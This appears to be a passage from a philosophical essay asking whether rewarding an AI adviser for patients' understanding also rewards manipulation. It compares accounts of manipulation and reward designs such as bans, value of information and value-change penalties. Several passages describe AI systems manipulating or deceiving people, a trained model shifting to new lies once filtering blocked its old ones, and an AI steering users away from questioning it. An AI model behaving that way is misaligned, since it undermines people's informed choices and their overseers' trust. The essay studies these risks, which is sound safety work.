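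Whether a conversation harms someone depends on what we compare it with. A patient whose adviser drilled her on three facts knows more than if she had stayed at home, but less than if the adviser had taught her properly. Carroll and colleagues cite one definition that compares her position with what would have happened without the action, and they acknowledge that choosing such baselines involves value judgements.

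### Five ways to raise a score

The accounts disagree most about behaviour that is neither plain teaching nor plain fraud. Suppose that the hospital's adviser does five things, each of which raises patients' quiz scores:

- **A clear lesson.** It explains accurately how the treatments compare and why.
- **A flattering tone.** It keeps praising the patient's questions, which keeps her listening.
- **A false simplification.** It tells her that surgery "removes the problem", though in some patients the problem comes back.
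- **Frightening examples.** It tells her a true story about a man who ignored a swollen leg after his operation and died of a blood clot, because patients remember such stories.
- **Hidden drilling.** It keeps returning to the three facts on the quiz, while presenting the conversation as a general overview.

The table gives the most plausible verdicts on whether each case is manipulation. The "non-rational means" column uses the looser version of bypassing reason. The last two columns apply Klenk's account, first to an adviser that aims at real understanding and then to one that aims only at the score.

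| Behaviour | Non-rational means | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Klenk: aims at understanding | Klenk: aims at score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lesson | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Flattering tone | Yes | If it gives her too high an opinion of herself | No | If she misses its purpose | Probably not | Yes |
| False simplification | No | If she takes it literally | No | Yes, unless the adviser admits it | If it obscures the real reasons | Yes |
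| Frightening examples | Yes | If her fear outruns the risk | No | If she misses their purpose | Probably not | Yes |
| Hidden drilling | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | It would have no reason to do this | Yes |

If manipulation had to bypass reasoning entirely, none of the five behaviours would be manipulative. None is manipulative on the pressure account either, because the adviser doesn't penalise the patient for failing to learn. It could start to do so if it nagged her to go over the figures again or seemed hurt when she wanted to stop.

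The accounts differ on the flattery and the frightening story because both work through emotion. On the looser bypassing account, that is enough for them to count as manipulation, but so do graphic warnings about smoking. The trickery account is more useful because its verdict depends on whether the emotion fits the facts. If clots are a serious danger after this operation, some fear is appropriate and may even save her life. If clots are very rare and lasting pain is common, the story directs her attention to the wrong risk, even though every word of it is true.

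The bypassing account makes the opposite mistake with the false simplification, which it doesn't count as manipulation. The patient reasons normally from what she hears, so nothing has bypassed her reasoning, but what she hears is false. On the trickery account, this is manipulation if she takes the statement literally. Noggle's 1996 version also requires the adviser to regard her belief as faulty. The adviser might not do so if it considered the statement true enough for her purposes, as Elgin might.

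Hidden drilling comes closest to counting as manipulation on every account, but on the hidden-influence account it counts only while it stays hidden. Suppose the adviser says at the start, "I'm going to concentrate on the three facts in your quiz." The influence is now open, and the patient no longer mistakes the three facts for an overview, but she still leaves knowing only those three. If the adviser announced the drilling because doing so raises scores further, it is still manipulation on Klenk's account.

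Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, discusses a real case in which disclosure might be manipulative. Over 90 per cent of American lenders use the FICO algorithm to judge whether people are creditworthy, and the kinds of data behind the score are public. The philosopher Hao Wang argues that people who learn what raises their score come to accept the underlying norms, such as always paying on time, without asking whether the system is fair. Wang claims that this exploits a weakness, but Klenk doubts it, because following norms is an ordinary part of human life. He thinks disclosure becomes manipulative when companies use it without caring whether it shows people any reasons. A hospital that published its list of quiz topics only to raise scores could be called manipulative on the same grounds.

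### Aiming at understanding and aiming at the score

The last two columns differ even for the clear lesson, where the words are the same. Two advisers might give identical explanations of why surgery has the better survival rate, one because the explanation lets the patient see why, and the other because patients who hear it get more questions right. If a rhyme would get the same number of questions right in half the time, without giving the patient any idea of the reasons, the first adviser would still explain, but the second would switch to the rhyme. By Klenk's test, the second adviser is manipulating the patient even when it explains, just as Gorin's politician manipulates voters with good arguments.

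The conclusion that the first adviser doesn't manipulate depends on what understanding is. If Hills is right, an adviser can't give the patient understanding without showing her how a fact and its reason are connected. Cope and McBurney, by contrast, define understanding only by the outcome. An adviser that aimed at understanding in their sense would invent evidence whenever that worked better, which would be manipulation on Klenk's account.

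It is also hard to tell what a trained adviser is aiming at. The hospital may have written the quiz because it wanted patients to see reasons, but training rewarded only the scores. The trained adviser might choose its words to help patients see reasons, to raise their scores, or for neither purpose. Klenk's remarks about YouTube suggest looking at what the system optimises for. By that test, every adviser trained only on quiz scores would be manipulative, however well it taught.

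Looking at the policy itself seems fairer, and we can get some evidence about it. If two copies of the adviser trained on different quizzes both teach all ten facts, the score for the tested facts doesn't explain what they teach. That wouldn't prove they aim to reveal reasons, but it would weaken the case for indifference.

In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to pass his test even in principle, since most of them couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. This argument is weaker now that language models discuss causes and reasons at length. But an adviser can state a reason well and still have chosen to state it only for its effect on the score.

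On Klenk's account, a teacher who explains fractions well only because her pay depends on the exam results is also manipulating her pupils, even if they learn everything they should and she never misleads them. Many readers will take this as a sign that the account is too broad. Even if we accept the account, it supports only part of Armstrong's claim. It counts the second adviser as manipulative because that adviser is indifferent to reasons, but it doesn't count the first as manipulative, though the first aims at a mental state just as directly.

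### Rules that combine means and effects

Some legal rules combine a test of the means with a test of the result. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The prohibition applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

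The ban might therefore apply if a patient suffered from surgery that she chose because hidden drilling had kept her from hearing about lasting pain. It wouldn't apply if she would have chosen surgery anyway. The Act doesn't define "manipulative", so a court would still face the disagreements in the table. People could also dispute whether "purposefully" covers a technique that an adviser picked up by trial and error. Other laws already differ on intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

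In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution takes a different approach, mainly restricting the means of influence. Claude is not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

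These rules draw on several of the philosophical accounts. The test of accuracy and relevance resembles Noggle's standards for emotions and attention, and the story about the blood clot would pass it only if clots were a real danger that mattered to the patient's decisions. The point about disclosure resembles the hidden-influence view, but it serves as a warning sign of manipulation rather than a definition of it.

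The two texts differ most clearly over deception that helps the person deceived. The EU ban probably does not cover an adviser that understates a treatment's success rate to offset a patient's optimism, if the patient chooses better as a result and suffers no significant harm. Anthropic's constitution rules this out, because Claude is not supposed to deceive people even with white lies.

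## If understanding were measured perfectly, would rewarding it still reward manipulation?

Suppose the hospital had a perfect test, so that the patient's score rose if and only if she understood her choice better. An adviser that drilled her on three facts, or convinced her that she understood, would then be rewarded only for what she had learned. Armstrong's second claim is that rewarding the adviser for this score would still reward manipulation, because the adviser would still be aiming at her mental state. Most means-based accounts don't support him. Outcome-based accounts seem to support him even less, because they judge an influence by the state it leaves the person in, and the patient ends up better informed.

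### Judging influence by where it leads

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) compares what a person comes to believe and choose with what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been shown all the available relevant information and given enough time to think about it. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in them.

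For example, suppose the patient thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that surgery would suit her better than drugs, and would settle on 60 per cent after reading everything. A statement that takes her to 75 per cent isn't deceptive, because it leaves her 15 points away instead of 20. One that takes her to 85 per cent moves her in the right direction but leaves her 25 points away, so it is deceptive if it tends to have this effect. For choices, Tarsney suggests asking whether the statement tends to make her switch to an option she would think worse if she were better informed. The informant at the slot machine fails this test, although the player's beliefs become more accurate.

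The definitions don't mention the speaker's beliefs or intentions. Tarsney points out that people disagree about whether AI systems have any, and that a system able to talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also doesn't require manipulation to be covert, because an advert can manipulate people who know it is an advert.

Tarsney relies on what the person herself would conclude rather than comparing her beliefs with the truth, because he thinks that comparison would permit paternalism and might even require it. For example, it could allow an AI to hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. He doesn't assume that the person would reason well, because researchers have to be able to create something close to the conditions in which she would reach her conclusion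 and see what people think.

A perfect understanding score would usually agree with this standard, but not always. A patient might read everything, think about it for a month and still wrongly conclude that the drugs can't fail. An adviser that corrected her would raise her understanding but move her away from the belief she would have endorsed. Read literally, Tarsney's definition counts that as deceptive. He could reply that a good explanation is part of the information she should have seen.

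Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers a more demanding standard. Under it, an AI counsels someone if it pushes her towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulates her if it pushes her away from them. He thinks this is worth considering but has several doubts. A person with literally infinite time might go mad, the result of her reflection might not be well defined, and many people might never reach true beliefs. He also wonders whether the standard defines manipulation at all, or is really a proposal for teaching an AI what people value. Armstrong had the same trouble with idealised outcomes in 2018.

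### Three hard cases

Suppose the adviser slips a pill into the patient's tea that gives her accurate beliefs about both treatments and the reasons for those beliefs. Her score rises sharply, and she would endorse all of her new beliefs on reflection. Most people would still say that the adviser had wronged her. The secret pill completely bypasses her rational decision-making. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI (2024)* uses "process harm" for what is wrong with the way an influence works, and argues that deception always involves a lot of it because deception bypasses people's rational decision-making.

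Tarsney's definitions cover only statements, so they don't apply to the pill. But he doesn't mind statements that work in a similar way, such as when an AI leads people to wise beliefs through intuition, or is so trustworthy that they believe it without deliberating, provided they would endorse the result. He could still object to drugging a patient without her consent, which would be wrong whether or not it was manipulation. The pill would seem much less objectionable if she had asked for it.

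The pill also makes it harder to define a perfect measure. On Pritchard's view, understanding has to come from a reliable source or method, so whether she understands her choice may depend on how the pill works. A measure that includes this is already partly an assessment of the means, while one based only on what she now believes and can do rewards the adviser for drugging her. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that a gain in understanding is enough to make an influence acceptable.

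Suppose the adviser explains accurately that 88 in 100 patients are alive five years after surgery, and the patient concludes that she is bound to survive because she is fit for her age. She understands her choice less well than before, but nobody would accuse the adviser of manipulating her. A bad result alone doesn't make an influence manipulative. Tarsney avoids this problem by judging a statement by what it tends to do, so an explanation that helps nearly everyone isn't deceptive just because it misleads one patient. If it misled most patients, he would call it deceptive even if the adviser was honest. He intends this result because he wants to hold AI systems to stricter standards than people.

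Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, is less willing to drop the requirement of intention. In one of his examples, Paul's actions cause Mary to form false beliefs without his intending it, which Cohen counts as manipulation but not deception. A reply to Byrnes describes the opposite combination, good intentions with a reliably bad result, in a conspiracy theorist who sincerely wants people to understand something that happens to be false. His good intentions might clear him of manipulation, but he would earn no reward under a perfect measure of understanding, so rewarding true understanding is useful whatever we call his behaviour. The same reward would also penalise an honest explanation that failed as much as a lie that did equal damage, so a low score isn't a reliable sign of manipulation.

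In the last case, the adviser has time for one more lesson. It could explain how surgeons choose patients or how the government funds the hospital, and either would improve the patient's understanding by the same amount. The adviser picks the lesson about funding, which is entirely true, because that lesson tends to make people vote for a particular party.

On Tarsney's account, the lesson is manipulative with respect to her vote only if it tends to move her away from how she would want to vote after hearing everything relevant. If more information would have led her to the same party, the adviser hasn't manipulated her, even though it chose the lesson for its political effect. Many people would find that hard to accept. But the understanding score didn't create the adviser's preference, since both lessons earn the same reward. The preference must have come from something else, perhaps a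 second reward or earlier training. A perfect score can therefore leave such a preference in place without rewarding it.

### The objection from teachers

A reader asked Armstrong whether, by his definitions, a teacher who aims to improve a student's understanding is manipulating the student. If so, "manipulation" covers nearly all teaching and no longer describes anything people need to prevent. If not, aiming at a mental state isn't enough for manipulation, and claim 2 needs a further premise.

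Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination. He didn't think drawing the necessary distinctions was impossible, but he said people have to use some of their values to do it. The reader answered that the truth about the world doesn't depend on anyone's values, so there might be a neutral way to share it, such as choosing the facts a student would find most surprising or most useful. An AI that did this wouldn't need an objective that refers to the student's mental states.

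Other readers doubted that choosing facts could be neutral, because nobody can learn everything and people's goals help determine which truths they learn. Armstrong's colleague added that usefulness is a poor test of manipulation. Telling someone a truth that only makes them sadder isn't useful to them, but it doesn't seem manipulative.

Armstrong also wrote that beliefs and values are "twisted together", and that in practice better understanding tends to make people more individualist and give them more power over the natural world. It also tends to reduce their respect for traditional practices and group identities, and their concern for things that are hard to measure. He generally welcomed these changes but could see why people with other values would object. He offered no evidence for the pattern, which surely depends on what people learn. A course on the history of a minority language,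 for example, might strengthen a group identity.

The reader noticed that Armstrong had moved from saying that explanation and manipulation both aim at mental states to saying that explanation has side effects on values. The second claim doesn't support the first. A parent may have a serious complaint if a biology lesson weakens her child's faith, but it doesn't follow that the teacher was manipulating the child.

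Teachers also can't avoid the issue by claiming to aim only at beliefs. The Chartered College of Teaching's *The value of a cognitive approach towards values education* says that values education aims to "inculcate" values in students. Tillson (2018), in *Is All Formative Influence Immoral?*, goes further. He thinks the point of schooling is to influence what kind of people pupils become, including their beliefs and desires, and that teachers often have good reason to encourage some of these outcomes and discourage others.

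Tillson also doubts that it is clear what a policy of not influencing children would look like. He can be confident that he has had no influence on Alexander the Great, but adults who had as little influence on children would leave them feral or dead. Leaving a child's natural tendencies alone isn't obviously best either, because children have a natural ability to become good pickpockets, an observation Tillson credits to Ken Robinson. This matters for definitions that compare a person with how she would have turned out if an AI had done nothing, because that outcome may not be especially good.

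### When teaching becomes indoctrination

If aiming at beliefs doesn't make a teacher an indoctrinator, something else must, and philosophers of education have considered the teaching method, the content, the teacher's intention and the result. A method-based account might identify indoctrination by endless repetition or the punishment of pupils who ask questions. A content-based account might limit it to doctrines that nobody can prove, such as religious or political ones, but would then have trouble explaining how a teacher could indoctrinate pupils by getting them to accept the laws of physics as unquestionable dogma.

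Ivan Snook's *Indoctrination and Education* (1972) argues that teachers indoctrinate if they intend pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. Harvey Siegel, in *Educating Reason* (1988), puts more weight on how pupils come to hold their beliefs, especially whether they can still revise them in light of reasons. He recognises that adults have to give small children many beliefs before the children can assess reasons, and he doesn't think this has to be indoctrination if it helps the children learn to assess them later. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena connect indoctrination with closed-mindedness.

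Snook and Siegel use different tests for indoctrination, but neither would call the adviser an indoctrinator merely because it aimed to improve the patient's understanding. For Snook, the adviser would be indoctrinating her only if it wanted her to go on believing in surgery even if new trials showed that the drugs worked better. For Siegel, it would depend on whether she could change her mind if she read those trials.

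A good enough account of understanding would include part of this requirement. Elgin requires a person's commitments to be responsive to evidence, and Hills requires her to be able to use the connection between a fact and its reason. If the perfect test measured understanding in either sense, an adviser couldn't earn much reward by producing dogmatic believers, or just by getting the patient to trust it. That trust might still be reasonable. Tillson reports Michael Hand's point that people who are badly placed to judge something, such as a medical question, ought rationally to defer to those who can. But deferring to a doctor doesn't give the patient the doctor's understanding.

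The pill would still be a problem, because it could also make the patient responsive to evidence. But many of the influences that people fear from an AI, including dogma, dependence and slogans, would get little or no reward under such a test. Armstrong's second claim is less worrying than it sounds, because in the "particular set of mental states" that the AI aims at, the patient can check what it told her.

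### Whether the facts or the influencer set the target

The objection from teachers suggests a distinction that Armstrong's argument leaves out. A teacher and a salesman both aim at a mental state, but only the teacher chooses that state according to the facts. A teacher who wants a pupil to know which treatment has the better survival rate would teach the opposite if the trials had come out the other way. A salesman who earns a commission on surgery would still want her to believe that surgery had the better rate.

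We can write this in the notation used earlier, with $h_1$ for the patient's state of mind after the conversation and $w$ for the facts about the treatments. The two rewards have the forms

$$R_{\text{understanding}} = U(h_1, w), \qquad R_{\text{persuasion}} = V(h_1)$$

A patient who correctly believes that surgery has the better survival rate gets a high $U$. If drugs had the better rate, the same belief would get a low $U$, but the salesman's $V$ would be just as high. The prosecutor who wanted only convictions and the model that Hackenburg and colleagues tuned to shift opinions both had rewards like $V$.

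One reply to Byrnes proposes that an AI could try to get people to fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, without trying to control what they conclude. If someone understood a powerful argument and still dismissed it because of a prejudice, the AI wouldn't try to change their mind. The patient's adviser could similarly make sure she understood the case for surgery and then let her refuse the operation. This approach fits well with a reward for understanding, provided the hospital doesn't also give marks for agreeing that surgery is better.

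The distinction answers the strong form of Armstrong's claim, that aiming at a mental state is itself manipulation. It doesn't rule out bad means such as the pill, since the facts also determine which beliefs the pill implants. The adviser could still leave the patient with a one-sided picture, because the facts don't determine which of them she should learn.

Suppose ten facts bear on her choice, five in favour of surgery and five in favour of drugs, and the adviser has time to teach her only five. If each fact counts equally, she gets half marks after any of the 252 possible selections, including the five facts in favour of surgery. A better measure would also test whether she understood how the treatments compare overall, and she would do badly on that after the one-sided lesson. But somebody has to decide how much each fact should count in the comparison, and the trials can't settle whether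 an extra year of life is worth an extra year of pain.

Presenting all the options without recommending one doesn't remove this difficulty. Tillson points out that a teacher's values already show in which options are presented and the reasons given for choosing them. Because no lesson is neutral, "teach her the truth" is an incomplete instruction, and whoever completes it will influence what the learner chooses, though this doesn't make every lesson manipulative.

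### Changing what people want by telling them the truth

The distinction also depends on the adviser being able to change the patient's beliefs without changing her desires. Byrnes doubts this. He wants future AI systems to explain important and unfamiliar ideas to people, which he thinks requires an AI that cares whether they understand. Such an AI would nominally aim to change their beliefs, but he thinks it would affect their desires too, because the two are entangled.

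Max Harms, whose work on corrigibility Byrnes discusses, distinguished facts that change people's plans from facts that change their values. Learning that a shop has closed changes someone's plan to go there, but not what they want. Harms would be happy for an AI to tell him that, but not for it to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. k polym, another commenter, also thought that separating preferences from plans would narrow the problem. If we treat someone's preferences as fixed, honest advice is easier to tell from manipulation, because honest advice gives her a truthful picture of what the adviser expects to happen.

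This works for much of what the hospital's adviser would say. Learning that an operation has a long waiting list might change the patient's plan without changing what she values. But if she hears in detail what it is like to live with chronic pain, she may come to care more about avoiding it. She may also understand her choice better, because one thing she lacked was a good idea of what pain would mean for her. If so, a perfect measure would credit the adviser for the gain in understanding and deduct nothing for the change in her values. It's not clear that it should deduct anything, since people often want to learn what matters in life from those who have been through it.

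A penalty for changing values would prevent both good and bad changes. Harms proposed penalising an AI for making people's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. He called this a stopgap because it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

The commenter on Armstrong's post who worried about people's competing motives also imagined an AI that explains to one part of a person's mind how the other parts work. Suppose the patient wants to avoid pain but also to be brave for her family. The adviser might show her, correctly, that much of her wish to be brave is a wish to impress her father. She would then understand herself better, and might also stop caring about being brave. Whether the adviser had helped or manipulated her seems to depend partly on whether her wish to be brave was worth keeping, which her score doesn't measure.

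The commenter suspected that this problem has no fully general solution. He suggested starting with a rough model of what the person approves of and using it to limit what the AI may explain or ask, and Armstrong agreed.

### Is there a precise line between guidance and manipulation?

Byrnes thinks the difficulty may lie in the concept of manipulation itself. When Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the action to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. According to Byrnes, this treats a person's will as uncaused, but even Ahmed's deepest desires have causes, including his biology, his upbringing and what other people have told him. The better an AI could predict how Ahmed would respond to each sentence, the harder it would be to say which of his decisions were really his own.

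Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He notes that there are books called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* but not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*. He currently guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", a precise definition that a powerful AI couldn't exploit, or at least none useful in practice. He worries that an AI with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation would gradually change what people want while classing its behaviour as helpful advice. His argument concerns future AI with brain-like motivation, and he declines to apply it to language models.

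Several replies defended the ordinary concept of manipulation. One pointed out that there are clear cases, and that people can consent to influence from therapists and coaches. Another reader answered that quite a few clients later feel that their therapist or coach manipulated them, so agreeing in advance doesn't rule out manipulation. A further reply described deception without mentioning free will. In that description, one agent tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the second agent wrong beliefs, and the second agent acts on them in a way that serves the first. Byrnes accepted that some related concepts can be made precise, and said he had discussed free will only to show that a definition of manipulation might not exist.

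In the most ambitious reply, a commenter argued that a precise concept probably does exist. A general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and the part working on each one mustn't take over the other parts. So any mind that can solve hard problems must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. The commenter admitted that this argument doesn't identify the concept. Byrnes thought people manage without it, because they keep the larger goal in mind while working on the smaller one.

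In another reply, a commenter replaced "manipulation" with the idea of a legitimate change of mind. People normally expect their future opinions to be better informed than their present ones, except those they might form while drunk or after someone has systematically misled them. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more once they had tried it. An AI could similarly avoid changes that a person wouldn't now regard as legitimate. This approach gives a reasonable result for the pill, which a patient could accept or refuse in advance. The commenter conceded that what makes a change legitimate is an open question, and expected the answer to be as complex as human values.

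Readers also mentioned a proposal in a report on eliciting what AI systems know. As one reader understood it, an AI would act only if the person's possible future selves approved overall, including the selves who would exist if the AI had acted differently. Suppose an advert makes anyone who sees it want to fill the world with paperclips. The self who had seen it would approve, but most of the others would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show it. This is better than asking only the self who was influenced, but somebody would have to decide which future selves count and how much.

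None of these replies gives the precise definition Byrnes was looking for. But a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary, and the lack of one doesn't make every explanation manipulative. One commenter thought human judgement could handle the borderline cases well enough to give good results, which seems reasonable for a teacher or a doctor. Another reader worried that an AI with goals of its own would search for influences that people fail to recognise as manipulation, and human judgement would be least reliable in those cases.

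### What survives of the claim

Armstrong's claim is false if it means that rewarding true understanding always rewards manipulation. The teacher who wants pupils to see what the evidence shows is a convincing counterexample, and an adviser could earn a perfect score by helping people see the same thing. A weaker version of the claim is still true. The reward favours steering, and it treats acceptable and manipulative means alike unless the difference affects how much the person understands.

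Suppose a calm lesson would raise the patient's understanding from 0.3 to 0.6, while frightening her first would make her concentrate and raise it to 0.65. Even a perfect test would reward the adviser 0.05 more for frightening her, because she really does understand more. On the trickery account, frightening her is manipulation if her fear is out of proportion to the danger. The test would then reward manipulation, but only because manipulation happens to teach her more in this case.

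## Can a reward be designed so that only teaching pays?

Better measurement alone won't make teaching the only way to earn the reward, since even a perfect test can give the frightening lesson a higher score. Other proposals limit what the adviser may do, change what the reward counts, or add a second AI to examine the patient or argue with the first. Each of these blocks some shortcuts but leaves at least one open.

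### Forbid the worst methods, or permit only good ones

Armstrong's first remedy was to ban certain manipulative practices. In training, this usually means applying a penalty whenever a judge spots a banned practice, like the penalty on maths tutors for handing over solutions. The frightening lesson earned 0.05 more reward than the calm one. With a penalty of 0.2, its average reward falls below the calm lesson's once the judge catches more than a quarter of such lessons.

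Armstrong expected bans to help most if the AI's abilities are limited, since a weaker system may have no subtler method to use instead. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, compares his worry about more capable systems to the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an AI that can't use one method switches to the most similar one still allowed. The booking model that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar on a small scale when filtering stopped its lies.

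A commenter on Armstrong's argument preferred to list what an AI may do. In computer security, systems that reject everything except known safe items are typically more secure than systems that accept everything except known threats. The commenter also thought explaining would be easier to specify than improper manipulation. A hospital could allow its adviser only to quote figures from trials, compare them, define terms and answer questions. That would exclude flattery, frightening stories and secret pills even if nobody had anticipated them.

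The list wouldn't exclude drilling, because an adviser can quote the same three figures over and over. It wouldn't stop the adviser from steering people through the choice and order of true figures either. It would also rule out some good teaching, such as an apt analogy, or the story about the blood clot if clots are a serious danger.

Max Harms has suggested a cautious way to build up such a list when training an AI to accept correction. Developers would start with a small set of familiar tasks, work out as fully as they can what manipulation would look like in each, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. They would then relax the restrictions gradually. This suits a hospital adviser better than a general assistant, because the adviser's task is narrow.

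### Give the adviser the patient's own goals

Armstrong's second remedy was to bring the AI's values close to people's. The closer they are, the less the AI needs to manipulate people, and the milder any manipulation will be. For example, an adviser that gains nothing from more operations being performed has no reason to exaggerate the benefits of surgery.

But an adviser can share the patient's goals and still pursue them by bad means. If it is confident that surgery suits her and she seems likely to refuse, frightening her into it serves their shared goal. A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that an AI aiming at what someone will value in the future has almost unlimited leeway to push her toward those values. He preferred an AI that follows instructions. The user would tell it to avoid anything she considers manipulative and to report borderline cases. In his example, the AI admits that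 it likes pink ponies and has been emphasising them when it describes possible futures. The user can then allow or forbid this.

Another commenter thought a clever AI could get around the arrangement by manipulating the user into never asking the question, getting someone else to ask it, or choosing a form of influence that sounds harmless when honestly described. Armstrong's remedy also requires engineers to get human values into the AI first.

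### Choose facts by their value to the listener

The commenter who favoured permitted lists also proposed that the AI choose facts by their value of information. This is how much better someone can expect her choice to turn out if she learns something before choosing. For options $a$ with payoff $u(a)$ and a piece of information $I$, it is

$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid I]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

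Suppose the patient rates surgery at 0.7 and thinks the drugs are equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.8 to her. If she chooses now, she takes surgery and expects 0.7. If she first finds out which value is right, half the time she will switch to the drugs and get 0.8, and otherwise she will stay with surgery and get 0.7. She then expects 0.75, so the information is worth 0.05.

This reward gives an AI no incentive to drill a person on a figure she already knows, because repeating it has no value to her. It also doesn't reward the prosecutor's test, which has no value to the judge because it doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. An AI that chose evidence by its value to the judge would disclose everything.

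The commenter wanted the AI to estimate this value from a model of the listener's beliefs and preferences rather than from her reaction. If an AI earned its reward whenever a student pressed a button marked "interesting", it might pick a "fact" that triggered an epileptic seizure in which the student pressed the button.

Armstrong's colleague replied that value of information is the wrong tool for deciding what to tell somebody else. Calculated from the listener's own beliefs, it can never be negative, even when the speaker knows that a true fact will hurt her. In the slot-machine example, if the player's uncertainty about the right lever's average payout follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, she expects a full record of that lever to gain her about 0.08 per pull, because it might show that she should switch. In fact, the record makes her switch to the worse lever, which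 lowers her average payout by about 0.17 per pull.

An AI that knew both payouts could use its own beliefs to calculate how she would fare. It would then show her both records or neither. The colleague disliked defining manipulation this way, and it would also let an adviser withhold true results from a patient because it expected her to misuse them.

The estimate has two further weaknesses as a reward. First, it depends on what she wants. Whether a cake contains chocolate matters more to someone who loves chocolate, and a patient may still be working out how much she minds pain. Second, it assumes that she takes in everything she is told. A dense table of trial results and a clear explanation of that table get the same credit, so this reward removes the incentive to manipulate her partly by removing the incentive to teach her. Nobody in the discussion tested the idea.

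### Penalise changes to what she wants

Harms's 2024 penalty is meant to stop an AI from changing what people want. His formula multiplies the AI's score for empowering someone by a similarity between 0 and 1. The similarity compares the values she would probably have under the AI's policy, $\pi$, with those she would have if the AI did nothing, $\pi_0$. With a learning gain in place of Harms's score, the hospital's version would be

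$$R = \text{learning gain} \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

One similarity measure Harms suggests is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose that without a lesson, the patient is equally likely to end up caring most about survival or about avoiding pain. A vivid lesson on chronic pain would raise her understanding by 0.30, but would also give her an 80 per cent chance of caring most about avoiding pain. The similarity would then be about 0.82, which would reduce the reward to 0.25. A drier lesson that raises her understanding by 0.27 without affecting her values would earn the full 0.27, so the adviser would choose the drier lesson.

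The adviser loses the same amount whether or not the vivid lesson is manipulation. Byrnes thought the proposal was worse than Harms admitted, because plain facts also change what people want. He softened this criticism after Harms distinguished values from plans, but the hospital would find that distinction hard to apply. A patient who switches from surgery to drugs may have changed her plan or her values, and her choice looks the same either way.

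A commenter pointed out that the penalty also stops an AI from protecting people against others. If a company's advertising would have changed the patient's values without the adviser, the changed values become the baseline, and the adviser is penalized for warning her. Harms agreed, and added that in the extreme the AI might manipulate her on the advertiser's behalf. He suggested comparing the AI's policy with a brief pause instead of permanent inaction, since a patient's values will hardly change if the adviser pauses for a minute.

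Another commenter suggested allowing an ordinary amount of influence. Someone who asks an AI to teach her philosophy expects to change her mind about a few things, so the AI should teach her in a typical way and avoid methods with an unusually large effect on her values. Harms thought this promising, but he worried that an AI might use its permitted influence on a deal with a propagandist. The commenter then added that both the amount and the manner of influence should be typical. This version of the penalty seems the easiest for a hospital to adapt, because the hospital could compare the adviser's effect on patients with that of good doctors.

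Harms has since discarded the formula that contained the penalty, because of a flaw in how it measured people's power. He had already advised against using the formula for training.

### Make the adviser indifferent to her conclusion

An AI could also provide relevant information without trying to bring about any particular belief or desire. The patient might still change her mind, but nobody would have chosen the information to steer her in a particular direction. This would remove the salesman's incentive. Byrnes grants that the idea fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation and "has a lot going for it".

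Byrnes rejects it because he wants advanced AI to discover important truths and explain them. He thinks such an AI should be like a disagreeable nerd who wants people to understand, notices where they are confused and works out how to put things more clearly. Working that out is a form of steering. He doubts that an AI with a brain-like motivation system could explain "something novel and unintuitive" without caring whether the listener grasps it.

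For example, surgery might have the lower survival rate after one year but the higher rate after five, because most of its risk comes early. A patient who hears this may conclude that surgery is simply more dangerous. An adviser indifferent to her understanding can move on, having said something true, while one that cares about it will notice the mistake, draw her a graph and check again.

Byrnes's argument defeats the proposal that an AI should be indifferent to everything the patient believes. It is much weaker against the narrower proposal in the replies to him, that an AI should care whether people understand the arguments but not what they decide. The hospital could reward the adviser when the patient can state the best reasons for each treatment, regardless of which one she chooses. The adviser would then have to care whether she understands the graph, but not whether she chooses the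 operation.

A commenter suggested also making the permitted influence short-sighted, so that the AI would help people understand the question they had asked without considering what they might later do with the answer. If it foresaw a bad result, it could leave an open note explaining its worry, but it couldn't slant the discussion to prevent it. The commenter accepted that this would make the AI somewhat less useful. The limit also conflicts with delayed tests, because a reward that arrives weeks later gives the adviser a reason to influence what the patient does in the meantime.

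### Leave part of the patient out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more formal kind of indifference. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. Designers would remove the AI's incentive to control people's preferences instead of trying to describe good ones.

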